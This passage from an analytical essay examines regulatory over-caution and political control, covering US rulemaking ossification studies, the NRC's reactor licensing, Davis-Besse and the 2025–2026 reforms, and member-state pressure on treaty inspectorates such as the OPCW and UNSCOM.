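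Lutz and Cole blame confusion more than attachment to rules, and think the staff's response makes sense. Still, the result is the one Merton described. The participants were former insiders invited by an advocacy group, so their complaints are informed but may not be typical.

### Does procedure ossify an agency?

Over-caution can also come from outside an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and issue the final rule with a short explanation. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements to this simple procedure that agencies struggled to use it. Legal scholars call this ossification, a term the lawyer Donald Elliott had used for rule-making at a conference in 1990.

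McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, put most of the blame on the courts. In the early 1970s, federal judges in Washington began to take a "hard look" at new rules, and agencies had to justify them in detail and answer every significant objection. A company that dislikes a rule can therefore hire consultants to attack each technical claim in it, and the agency has to answer them all because a court might send the rule back over a single one. McGarity expected agencies to make fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more proposals and turn to less open methods, such as guidance documents.

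Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against the rules of the US Interior Department, which manages public land and wildlife. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout the period they wanted to study. They collected 2,792 proposals from 1950 to 1990, matched them with the final rules, and compared the years up to 1975 with later years, when ossification had supposedly set in.

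| | Up to 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Finished within about 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The Interior Department's average yearly output of rules rose by more than half, although the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service made fewer than before. Yackee and Yackee found no clear shift to press releases, internal orders or rules without public comment. Rules took longer to make, but only 17 took five years or more.

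They suggested that some of the extra time may have been worthwhile. In a typical 1959 rule, officials said only that they had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on its limits on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House.

Other tests found little sign of general paralysis. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all the active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect could fade or reverse for older proposals. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules found hardly any link between White House review and delay. William Jordan, a law professor, examined rules that the Washington appeals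 court had sent back between 1985 and 1995. In 61 such cases, only five agencies failed to recover at least part of what they had wanted. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, whose answers suggest that those agencies issue many rules too.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that most rules are uncontroversial and that nobody had meant to call those ossified. He thought the problem lay in roughly a hundred rules a year with large economic effects. He also pointed out that Yackee and Yackee had measured time from when an agency published its proposal, although the hardest work often comes earlier. A study of 90 EPA rules found that work took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce inferred that most of the Interior Department's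 rules had taken six to eight years. This inference is weak, because the EPA study covered limits on toxic air pollution and many of the department's rules were much simpler.

In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), McGarity accepted that the rulemaking process worked reasonably well for minor rules and many major ones, and limited his criticism to rules with especially high stakes. His main example was OSHA, the workplace safety agency, which wrote standards for asbestos, benzene and several other hazards in its early years and then slowed down. According to McGarity, it issued no significant health standard under George W. Bush. But that administration may not have wanted any, so its record is weak evidence about the effect of procedure.

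The narrower claim is harder to test, because the rules that companies fight hardest would probably be slow under any procedure. But Yackee and Yackee's own data give it some support. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but it finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules that quickly. Those rules involve disputed science and strong opponents.

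Guardian institutions mostly write rules of this harder kind. In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules suited to new types of reactor, and the NRC published its proposal in October 2024. Yackee and Yackee's method would have left out those five years and nine months. It also could not count rules that agencies never tried to write. McGarity thought that an agency that had struggled to make a rule would be reluctant to reopen it, even when it was out of date.

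Slow procedures delay new protections as well as new reactors, so they do not always make a regulator stricter. In 2013 OSHA proposed a limit on silica dust, which causes an incurable lung disease, and predicted that it would save nearly 700 lives a year.

### How the NRC licensed reactors before 2025

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours preparing the application. Those hours are about a year's work for 1,000 people. Much of the work was engineering that any new reactor would need, so the figures do not measure the burden of regulation alone.

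The NRC decided some other applications sooner. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and received its permit in December 2023. The NRC rejected Oklo's reactor application in January 2022, after 22 months, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Applicants are therefore partly responsible for some long reviews.

Congress makes the NRC recover most of its budget through fees. In 2023 it charged about $300 for each hour its staff spent on a review, so a review that took 100,000 staff hours would cost the applicant about $30 million. This spares taxpayers, but the applicant pays for every extra question. This lowers w in the earlier calculation, the share of the cost of delay that officials feel.

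Critics of the NRC often blame the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year from a licensed site, compared with about 3 from natural sources in the United States. ALARA requires operators to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, given cost and technology. The NRC applies it on the assumption that even a tiny dose adds a proportional risk of cancer, which some scientists dispute. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon that assumption.

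The ALARA principle, that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", has a stopping point on paper. In 1975 the NRC told designers to add equipment to cut releases if it would reduce the surrounding population's total dose for less than $1,000 per person-rem (10 millisieverts to one person). The rule would not have required a $5 million filter that saved 100 person-rem, because that works out to $50,000 per person-rem. The requirement to limit workers' doses has no such fixed figure, which makes "reasonably" easier to ignore in practice, as Merton would have predicted. ALARA's effect on the cost of reactors is hard to isolate because designers build it into shielding, layouts and work schedules from the start.

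### What regulation added to reactor costs

Regulation made American reactors more expensive. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC required many changes, including some to half-built plants. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that reactors which received their operating licences after the accident had taken roughly twice as long to build as earlier ones and cost nearly three times as much. But interest rates were also high in those years, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, which gave utilities less reason to hurry. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, before the accident.

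In a 2020 study of nuclear plant construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. The study does not cleanly separate soft costs from the costs of regulation, because some supervisors were there to document compliance.

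Recent projects show that a licence does not guarantee that a reactor will be built, or built on budget. The NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, about four years after the application, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. Their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion as builders struggled with an unfinished design and faulty components. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC also licensed reactors in Michigan, Texas, Florida and elsewhere that companies had not built by the end of 2024. NuScale's first customers, a group of western utilities, cancelled their project in November 2023 because its expected price had risen and too few towns had signed up.

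A regulator can still share the blame for a project that fails for commercial reasons, because every year of review adds interest costs and gives customers more time to lose patience. But faster licensing alone would not have made Vogtle cheap.

### The ADVANCE Act

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed 88 to 2. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement within a year. The new statement had to commit the agency to regulating efficiently, and in a way that did not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The old one had mentioned only protecting health, safety, security and the environment. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 describes the agency's job as protecting the public by enabling the safe use of nuclear technology.

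In the example of the two-year study, this amounts to telling officials to raise w. Congress changed how much delay should count but still required reactors to protect the public adequately. But a sentence in a mission statement does not change whom people blame after an accident, so officials may need something more concrete, such as a published estimate of what each year of delay costs.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised nuclear safety, objected that the change would in effect tell the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum. This worry is reasonable given what happened at the Atomic Energy Commission. An agency that judges its staff by how many reactors they approve could end up giving delay too much weight, with w above 100%. The word "unnecessarily" guards against this only if the NRC's staff feel free to say that a delay is necessary. But the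 change is not mission drift, because an elected legislature made it openly.

### Did slowness buy safety and trust?

Defenders of the NRC can point out that American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. In 1979, Chauncey Starr suggested that there was a 50% chance of such an accident every 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of going 4,000 reactor-years without one would be only about 0.1%, so either Starr was too pessimistic or the plants became safer.

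Slow approval of new designs can't explain that record, because nearly all of those reactors received construction permits by 1978, before the long reviews of recent decades. Better explanations are the NRC's inspections, the changes it ordered at existing plants, and the safety institute that utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island.

Long reviews sometimes find safety problems. In 2020, late in the NuScale review, the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety raised the possibility that water low in boron, which absorbs neutrons, could build up after a shutdown and let the chain reaction restart. NuScale changed the design. This was a real benefit, but it came from a few experts asking a hard question about a serious accident. The rest of the review contributed only if it helped those experts find the problem.

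The argument that careful reviews earn public trust is harder to test. In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rose to 55% in 2023, while the NRC's licensing process changed little. If support depended mainly on careful reviews, it should have been steadier. But it may also depend on things like fuel prices, and it might have fallen much further if the NRC had reviewed reactors faster and an accident had followed.

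### When over-caution counts as decay

An agency that takes six years to make a decision and still catches the dangerous flaws is expensive, but it can do its job. Over-caution becomes decay when it uses up what the agency needs to catch those flaws.

Procedure can use up reviewers' attention. Suppose a regulator has 100 reviewers and ten hazards to consider, one of which accounts for 90% of the risk. If its procedures require equal scrutiny of all ten, only ten reviewers will work on that one. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had found the right question, but the agency accepted a delay despite all its procedure.

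Slow procedure also drives away good engineers, who do not stay long where they mostly check paperwork. Participants in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's workshop described a "brain drain" at the NRC. The agency ranked first among federal agencies of its size for staff satisfaction from 2007 to 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023. Slow procedure was probably not the only cause, as participants also complained of rigid pay, slow hiring and few senior posts for technical specialists.

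A guardian can also lose political support by being too cautious. Few companies or voters will defend a regulator they know mainly for its delays. By 2024 hardly any senators were willing to vote against reforming the NRC, and in May 2025, less than a year after the ADVANCE Act became law, the president signed an executive order requiring much more drastic changes.

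## Political control of a national regulator: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

By May 2025 the president was among the NRC's critics, and he had more ways to act on his complaints than any company did. A government can control its regulator by appointing and dismissing its leaders, setting its budget, reviewing its draft rules, imposing deadlines and rewriting its mission. Voters ordinarily control officials through such powers, but the same powers make politicization possible, meaning the use of a technical body's staff, findings or budget to serve a government's aims.

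Changing a regulator's mission can have a wider effect than dismissing one official, because the new mission can influence thousands of small decisions that politicians never hear about. The NRC's history around 2000 is a good example of this kind of control.

### The budget threat of 1998

In June 1998 a Senate subcommittee proposed to eliminate more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff. Shirley Ann Jackson, the NRC's chairman, warned in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) that more than 500 of the cuts would be in power plant oversight, a loss of nearly 40% of the people responsible for reactor safety. The subcommittee had compared the NRC with the French and Japanese regulators. Jackson objected that France had one public utility and three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

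Congress soon settled for a much smaller cut, with the Senate and House bills taking about 4% off the NRC's request of $488.6 million. Jackson expected to lose about 170 posts, a quarter of the number first threatened. But the NRC (1998) told the Senate in July that it was already cutting back its reactor inspections and some of its safety research, and that the two bills would be a "catalyst" for a new approach in its next budget.

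The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wanted the pressure to continue. Its president urged Congress to authorize the agency's budget one year at a time until it was satisfied with the reforms (*Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*). In 1999 a commissioner commenting on the agency's plans complained of continuing pressure to cut the budget and speed up reform at the same time (NRC, 1999).

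In 2000 the agency adopted a strategic plan that kept public safety as the highest priority. Richard Meserve, the new chairman, said in the NRC's announcement that the goals also included "reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". The threat made this new goal hard to refuse, but it was probably not the only reason for it, since Jackson had agreed that the NRC's programme needed improvement.

### Davis-Besse

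Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four reactors found cracks in the steel sleeves that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. If a crack ran all the way round a sleeve, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the sleeve and let the cooling water escape. In August 2001 the NRC asked the 12 plants most at risk to inspect their lids by 31 December. Ten complied and an eleventh got 19 extra days. The owner of the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

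Davis-Besse had six sister reactors by the same maker, and inspectors had found cracks in all six. Someone who began with no idea how common such cracks were should have put the chance that Davis-Besse had them too at about 88%. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The agency's engineers, lawyers and top manager agreed to it, and the staff sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. The commissioners' assistants asked why running the plant on 5 January would be more dangerous than running it on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the 31 December deadline for convenience.

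A senior manager then telephoned the company to ask what it could offer to avoid the order. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and put an extra operator in the control room. On 28 November, 12 to 16 officials met to decide whether to issue the order, and nobody kept minutes. Three voted for it. The official in charge then held another vote, on whether anyone expected a sleeve to fail before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

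The NRC could issue an order if it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, but the officials were now asking whether they expected an accident. A regulator that waits until it expects an accident will almost never act, because the accidents it guards against are rare.

When the plant finally shut down, workers found cracks in five of its 69 sleeves. The acid had eaten a hole in the lid about five inches long and six inches deep, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the damage the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

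Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, reported on the decision in December 2002. His report is attached to a message by an engineer, Arora (2013), in *Davis-Besse*. Bell thought that delaying the inspections out of concern for the owner's finances fitted the goal of reducing burden but defeated the purpose of the inspections. He found that the staff seemed to have set their own unreasonably high standard for shutting a plant, which was absolute proof of a safety problem. They had failed to document why they accepted the company's offer. The official responsible for reactor licensing told Bell that if a decision saved a company money and kept the plant safe, "we should take that business case into consideration".

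The commissioners unanimously rejected four of Bell's five findings and accepted part of the fifth, about poor documentation. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, argued that safety had come first, because the experts had agreed that the short delay posed no significant danger. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when the agency made the decision.

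The staff had judged the cracks well, as Meserve said, but their estimate covered only the hazard they had thought of, and the inspection found another. Inspections are more useful than a calculation of known risks suggests, because they also reveal problems the calculation omits.

Bell described no intervention by any politician. The company's president told him that a telephone call from the NRC would have been enough to make him shut the plant, and the licensing official confirmed that the company had offered to shut it voluntarily. The officials had therefore avoided a fight that the company wasn't going to start. The budget threat of 1998 doesn't fully explain their reluctance, since some officials also feared losing in court. Still, Congress had pressed the agency to care more about companies' costs, and three years later the agency's staff did so without being asked again.

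### Executive Order 14300

President Trump first moved towards closer control in February 2025, when he required independent agencies to submit their rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs. He wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

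Trump's order changed the NRC's mission again. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Trump instructed it to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, while ensuring safety, and to consider the benefits for the economy and national security. This comes closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's double mandate to promote and regulate the industry, because an agency that facilitates nuclear power takes some responsibility for its growth.

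The NRC must now decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing one's operation within a year. It can pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. Caps on the total hourly fees charged to each applicant will enforce them. If a cap covered 60,000 hours of review at $300 an hour and a difficult safety question raised the total to 80,000 hours, the NRC would have to find $6 million elsewhere. Trump's complaint about the old system was fair, however, because an agency that charges by the hour has little reason to hurry.

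The order also required staff cuts, a smaller advisory committee and a review of the radiation standards. The NRC had to revise all its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. During a lapse in federal funding, the agency announced that work on the order would continue alongside critical safety tasks. The notice also appeared at the top of the NRC's page on the earlier failure, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

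### The power to dismiss commissioners

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC until that January and whose term ran until 2029. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause. Democrats had held three of the five seats, and his departure left each party with two.

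The Supreme Court decided the legal question a year later, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had fired a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong" and wrote that it gave the president a power that even the English Crown had lacked.

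The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that protected the independence of many agencies. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the court left open an exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now remove the heads of most independent regulators at will. The court treated the Federal Reserve separately and let one of its governors, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her case continued. The NRC licenses reactors, inspects them and fines their owners, so the reasoning that Roberts applied to the FTC seems to apply to its commissioners too.

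A president can now change the commission's majority without waiting for terms to end. By law, no party may hold more than three of the five seats, but the president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Those members are useful even when outvoted, because they can tell outsiders what is going wrong. In May 2026 a Democratic commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). Since June, the president has been able to fire a commissioner for making such statements in public.

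### The rules of October and November 2026

The NRC's first major rule under the order, in October 2026, lets companies reuse analysis and test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have overseen. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that about 140 people and organisations commented. Supporters, including the reactor company Valar Atomics, called the usual route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, worried that some of the data might be classified and that the two departments accept different risks. In response, the NRC added a clause confirming that its safety standards would not change.

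Repeating a good fuel test wastes money, but a regulator that reuses test data must be able to recognise a bad test. Japan's regulator spent nine years reviewing Hamaoka's earthquake estimate without finding the fraud in it. At the hearing in May, Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January, promised no rubber-stamping but did not directly answer senators who asked how the agency would check the departments' data. The Energy Department also promotes the reactors it tests, so it may not look very hard for their faults.

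On 3 November the NRC published new rules for contested hearings, in which people who object to a licence can challenge it before a panel. National Law Review (2026) calls them the most significant changes to the agency's procedures since 2004. The NRC expects hearings on new reactors to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest ones in under six. Judges can extend their deadlines for ruling on hearing requests only in extraordinary circumstances. NRC staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing, so challengers may have to find more of the evidence themselves. But the NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small local groups, and another that would have made challengers argue their whole case before learning whether a panel would hear it.

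The rule of 17 November narrows the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. Congress established the committee in law in 1957, a year after the Atomic Energy Commission had approved the reactor near Detroit despite the panel's doubts. Under the new rule, the committee would do only reviews that the NRC considers legally required and concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It would no longer automatically review applications to renew reactor licences, or review the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The commissioners could still ask it for a particular study.

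The committee would still review new designs, so it could still catch a flaw like the boron problem it found in NuScale's reactor. Older plants would be the most affected. Davis-Besse's reactor lid corroded over years of operation, and licence renewal gives outside experts a chance to ask how a plant is ageing. Members could still notice problems nobody had asked them about, but they would have fewer chances to find them and less power to make the NRC reply.

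The NRC estimates that the change would save about $390,000 a year. If a serious accident would cost $20 billion, a 1 in 51,000 increase in the yearly chance of one across the entire American fleet would cancel those savings. Faster decisions might be worth more than the money saved, and some of the abandoned reviews probably found nothing. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supports the rule, although the commissioners choose the committee's members.

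The NRC used a shortened procedure meant for changes it expects nobody to oppose seriously. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The agency would also treat any such comments as responses to a parallel proposal, so opponents could slow the change but not necessarily stop it. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would write the narrower role into law.

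### Overdue repair or lost independence?

The best evidence that the changes are an overdue repair comes from people who do not need to please the president. All but two of the senators who voted on the ADVANCE Act supported it, under a Democratic president. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General agreed in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) that applying rules written for large reactors to small ones can cause delay and cost without a matching gain in safety. The NRC also changed its hearing and data rules after receiving objections, which an agency that merely took orders would have had little reason to do.

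The main argument that the NRC has lost its independence is that its commissioners' jobs are insecure. Hanson's dismissal showed his colleagues that the president could end a term early without giving a legal reason, though it did not speed up a review. In July 2025 journalists reported that a member of Trump's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders at a meeting in May to expect to "rubber stamp" designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested. They cited unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Nieh insists that safety still comes first, and said in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

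The White House's budget proposal for 2027 is also worrying because it would cut the NRC's funding by 8.1% and its inspector general's by 24.2%. The NRC's inspector general exposed the reasoning behind the Davis-Besse delay, and a weaker one might miss a similar decision. Even the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank that supports faster licensing, warns that the reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent, expert oversight.

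Both sides are partly right because they are mostly talking about different things. An independent commission that had listened to its critics could have written most of the new rules. But it would not have let the president dismiss its members at will, and that power will remain after the licensing backlog is gone.

The accident record will not soon reveal whether the changes have made reactors less safe. Even if they tripled the chance of a core meltdown, from 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year to 3 in 10,000, a fleet of 95 reactors would have about a 75% chance of going ten years without one.

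Refusals would be more informative. If one application in ten has a fault serious enough to justify rejection, a careful regulator would approve 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. A long run of approvals would therefore be suspicious, unless applicants had improved or withdrawn weak proposals before a decision. Independent engineers could also repeat a random sample of the government tests that companies reuse. If they found errors that the NRC's reviewers had missed, critics of the data rule would have a strong case, but if the reviewers had already caught the errors, the NRC could fairly claim to have saved time without giving up its judgement.

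Inspection results are harder to interpret, because inspectors report fewer problems both when plants improve and when inspectors become more lenient. Equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns can help distinguish the two. If these fall along with inspection findings, the plants are probably getting better, but if they stay level while findings drop, inspectors have probably become more lenient.

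The most informative test of the NRC's independence would be another case like Davis-Besse, in which the staff strongly suspect a fault but cannot prove it, and both the owner and the White House want the reactor to keep running. An independent NRC would order an inspection, and the commissioners who supported the order would keep their jobs. A change of the party in the White House would also be informative. If the new administration kept the faster procedures and left the commissioners in place, the changes of 2025 and 2026 would look like a repair. If it dismissed the commissioners and reversed their technical judgements, companies and residents would learn that reactor safety now depends on which party holds the presidency.

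## How member states bend treaty verification bodies

A treaty inspectorate belongs jointly to the states it inspects, unlike the NRC, which belongs to a single government whose president can therefore dismiss its commissioners. The members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, fund it, appoint its director-general and vote on what to do about its findings. They also supply its staff, most of whom can stay for only seven years and may then want a job with their own government.

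The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from any government, but states can apply pressure without giving orders. They are unlikely to give up this influence, because few governments would open their chemical plants to inspectors over whom they had no say. Shared control has an advantage over the NRC's position, because a state that wants to bend the inspectorate usually has to persuade others to help.

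### Removing the head

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation, until May 2005. In February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign. In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the executive council, the 41 states that supervise the OPCW between its yearly conferences. The motion needed 28 votes but received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special conference of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

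Moving the vote from the council to the conference decided the outcome. A council decision requires the support of two-thirds of all members, so an abstention there helped Bustani. A conference decision requires two-thirds of the states that vote yes or no, so the 43 abstentions were not counted. The dismissal passed with the support of fewer than half of the states present.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging finances, being secretive and ruining staff morale. Bustani said that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said that Washington wanted to stop him bringing Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

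Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The OPCW had argued that this was a political decision that no court could review. The judges held that ending an official's appointment is an administrative act, even if the reasons are political, and that letting states do it at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing a director-general, but only after a proper hearing before an impartial body. They did not decide whether the American accusations were true, or whether the United States had made the threat.

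Bustani won his salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within about two months. The OPCW paid the damages, so the cost fell on all its members, including the seven that had voted to keep him. The ruling gives future directors-general a legal argument and some compensation, but removing another one would not cost a powerful state much.

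### Borrowed experts and borrowed equipment

Finding hidden weapons takes skills and equipment that mostly belong to intelligence services. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments.

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM had video cameras at many Iraqi sites, and its inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Barton Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders did not know,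 although the CIA had reportedly told their American deputy.

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but judged that discovery was unlikely and the stakes were high. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the coded transmissions and guessed what they were. Britain intercepted his message to Tehran and asked the Americans to explain in May 1997, little more than a year after the relays began working.

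Gellman's sources were mostly anonymous, and Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

UNSCOM had knowingly taken part in a different operation, which intercepted the radio messages that Iraq used to hide its weapons. The Americans gave UNSCOM the relevant parts and kept the rest. The press reported that the material helped the Americans choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

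Iraq banned UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, months before newspapers reported the spying, so spying alone does not explain UNSCOM's end. The reports did make it harder for UNSCOM to return, because they gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

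Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that earlier that year a UN panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan. This would help, because a government can't recall someone it doesn't employ. But it would not have exposed the antennas unless UNSCOM also had engineers able to check equipment that one country had designed, installed and maintained. An inspectorate could ask technicians from a rival country to open a sample of the equipment.

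Governments also spy on inspectorates from outside. On 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters, preparing to hack its networks, as McLeish recounts in *Chemical weapons*. The OPCW had just confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury. It found no sign that the officers had obtained any data.

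### Vetoes and majority votes

In August 2015, with Russian support, the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could only report whether an attack had happened. The Mechanism's investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They blamed the Islamic State group for two others.

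Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the Mechanism's renewal on 24 October and 16 November 2017. It also blocked a short extension that Japan proposed, and the Mechanism closed. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the sites of the attacks or kept an unbroken record of who handled the evidence. These were real weaknesses, and other countries raised some of them too. China wanted better site visits, and Ethiopia, which voted for renewal, had doubts about some conclusions.

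But the investigators did not deliver their report on Khan Shaykhun until 26 October, two days after the first veto, so its faults cannot explain that vote. Russia had wanted the council to see the report before deciding. Waiting would have made the Mechanism's survival depend on its latest findings, which gives investigators a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Egypt's ambassador argued that the council should separate the Mechanism's renewal from the report's findings, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*.

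Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference told the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It also allowed the director-general, at a member state's request, to help identify the perpetrators of an attack on that state's territory (OPCW, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, 2018).

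| Vote at the OPCW | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March 2002: ask Bustani to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | Failed |
| Conference, April 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | Passed |
| Conference, June 2018: power to assign blame | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| Council, October 2018: budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| Conference, November 2018: budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |

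In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Russia's delegate condemned the June decision as politicisation (Kalamanov, 2018). Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to do so. India and South Africa also voted no, so the opposition included more than Syria's friends. The convention lets the conference decide any matter within the convention's scope, but it does not mention assigning blame, and opponents thought that adding this power required a formal amendment.

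The British-led side used its political power legitimately. It plainly hoped that the OPCW would blame Syria, but it won an open vote and left the investigators to decide what the evidence showed. The losing states then took the dispute into the budget. In October the council fell one vote short of approving the money for 2019, and the full conference had to overrule it. In November 2026 Iran was still asking for a return to consensus, according to Mehr News Agency's *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*. Consensus would reduce conflict in the OPCW, but it would also let an accused state block any action against itself.

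### The dispute over Douma

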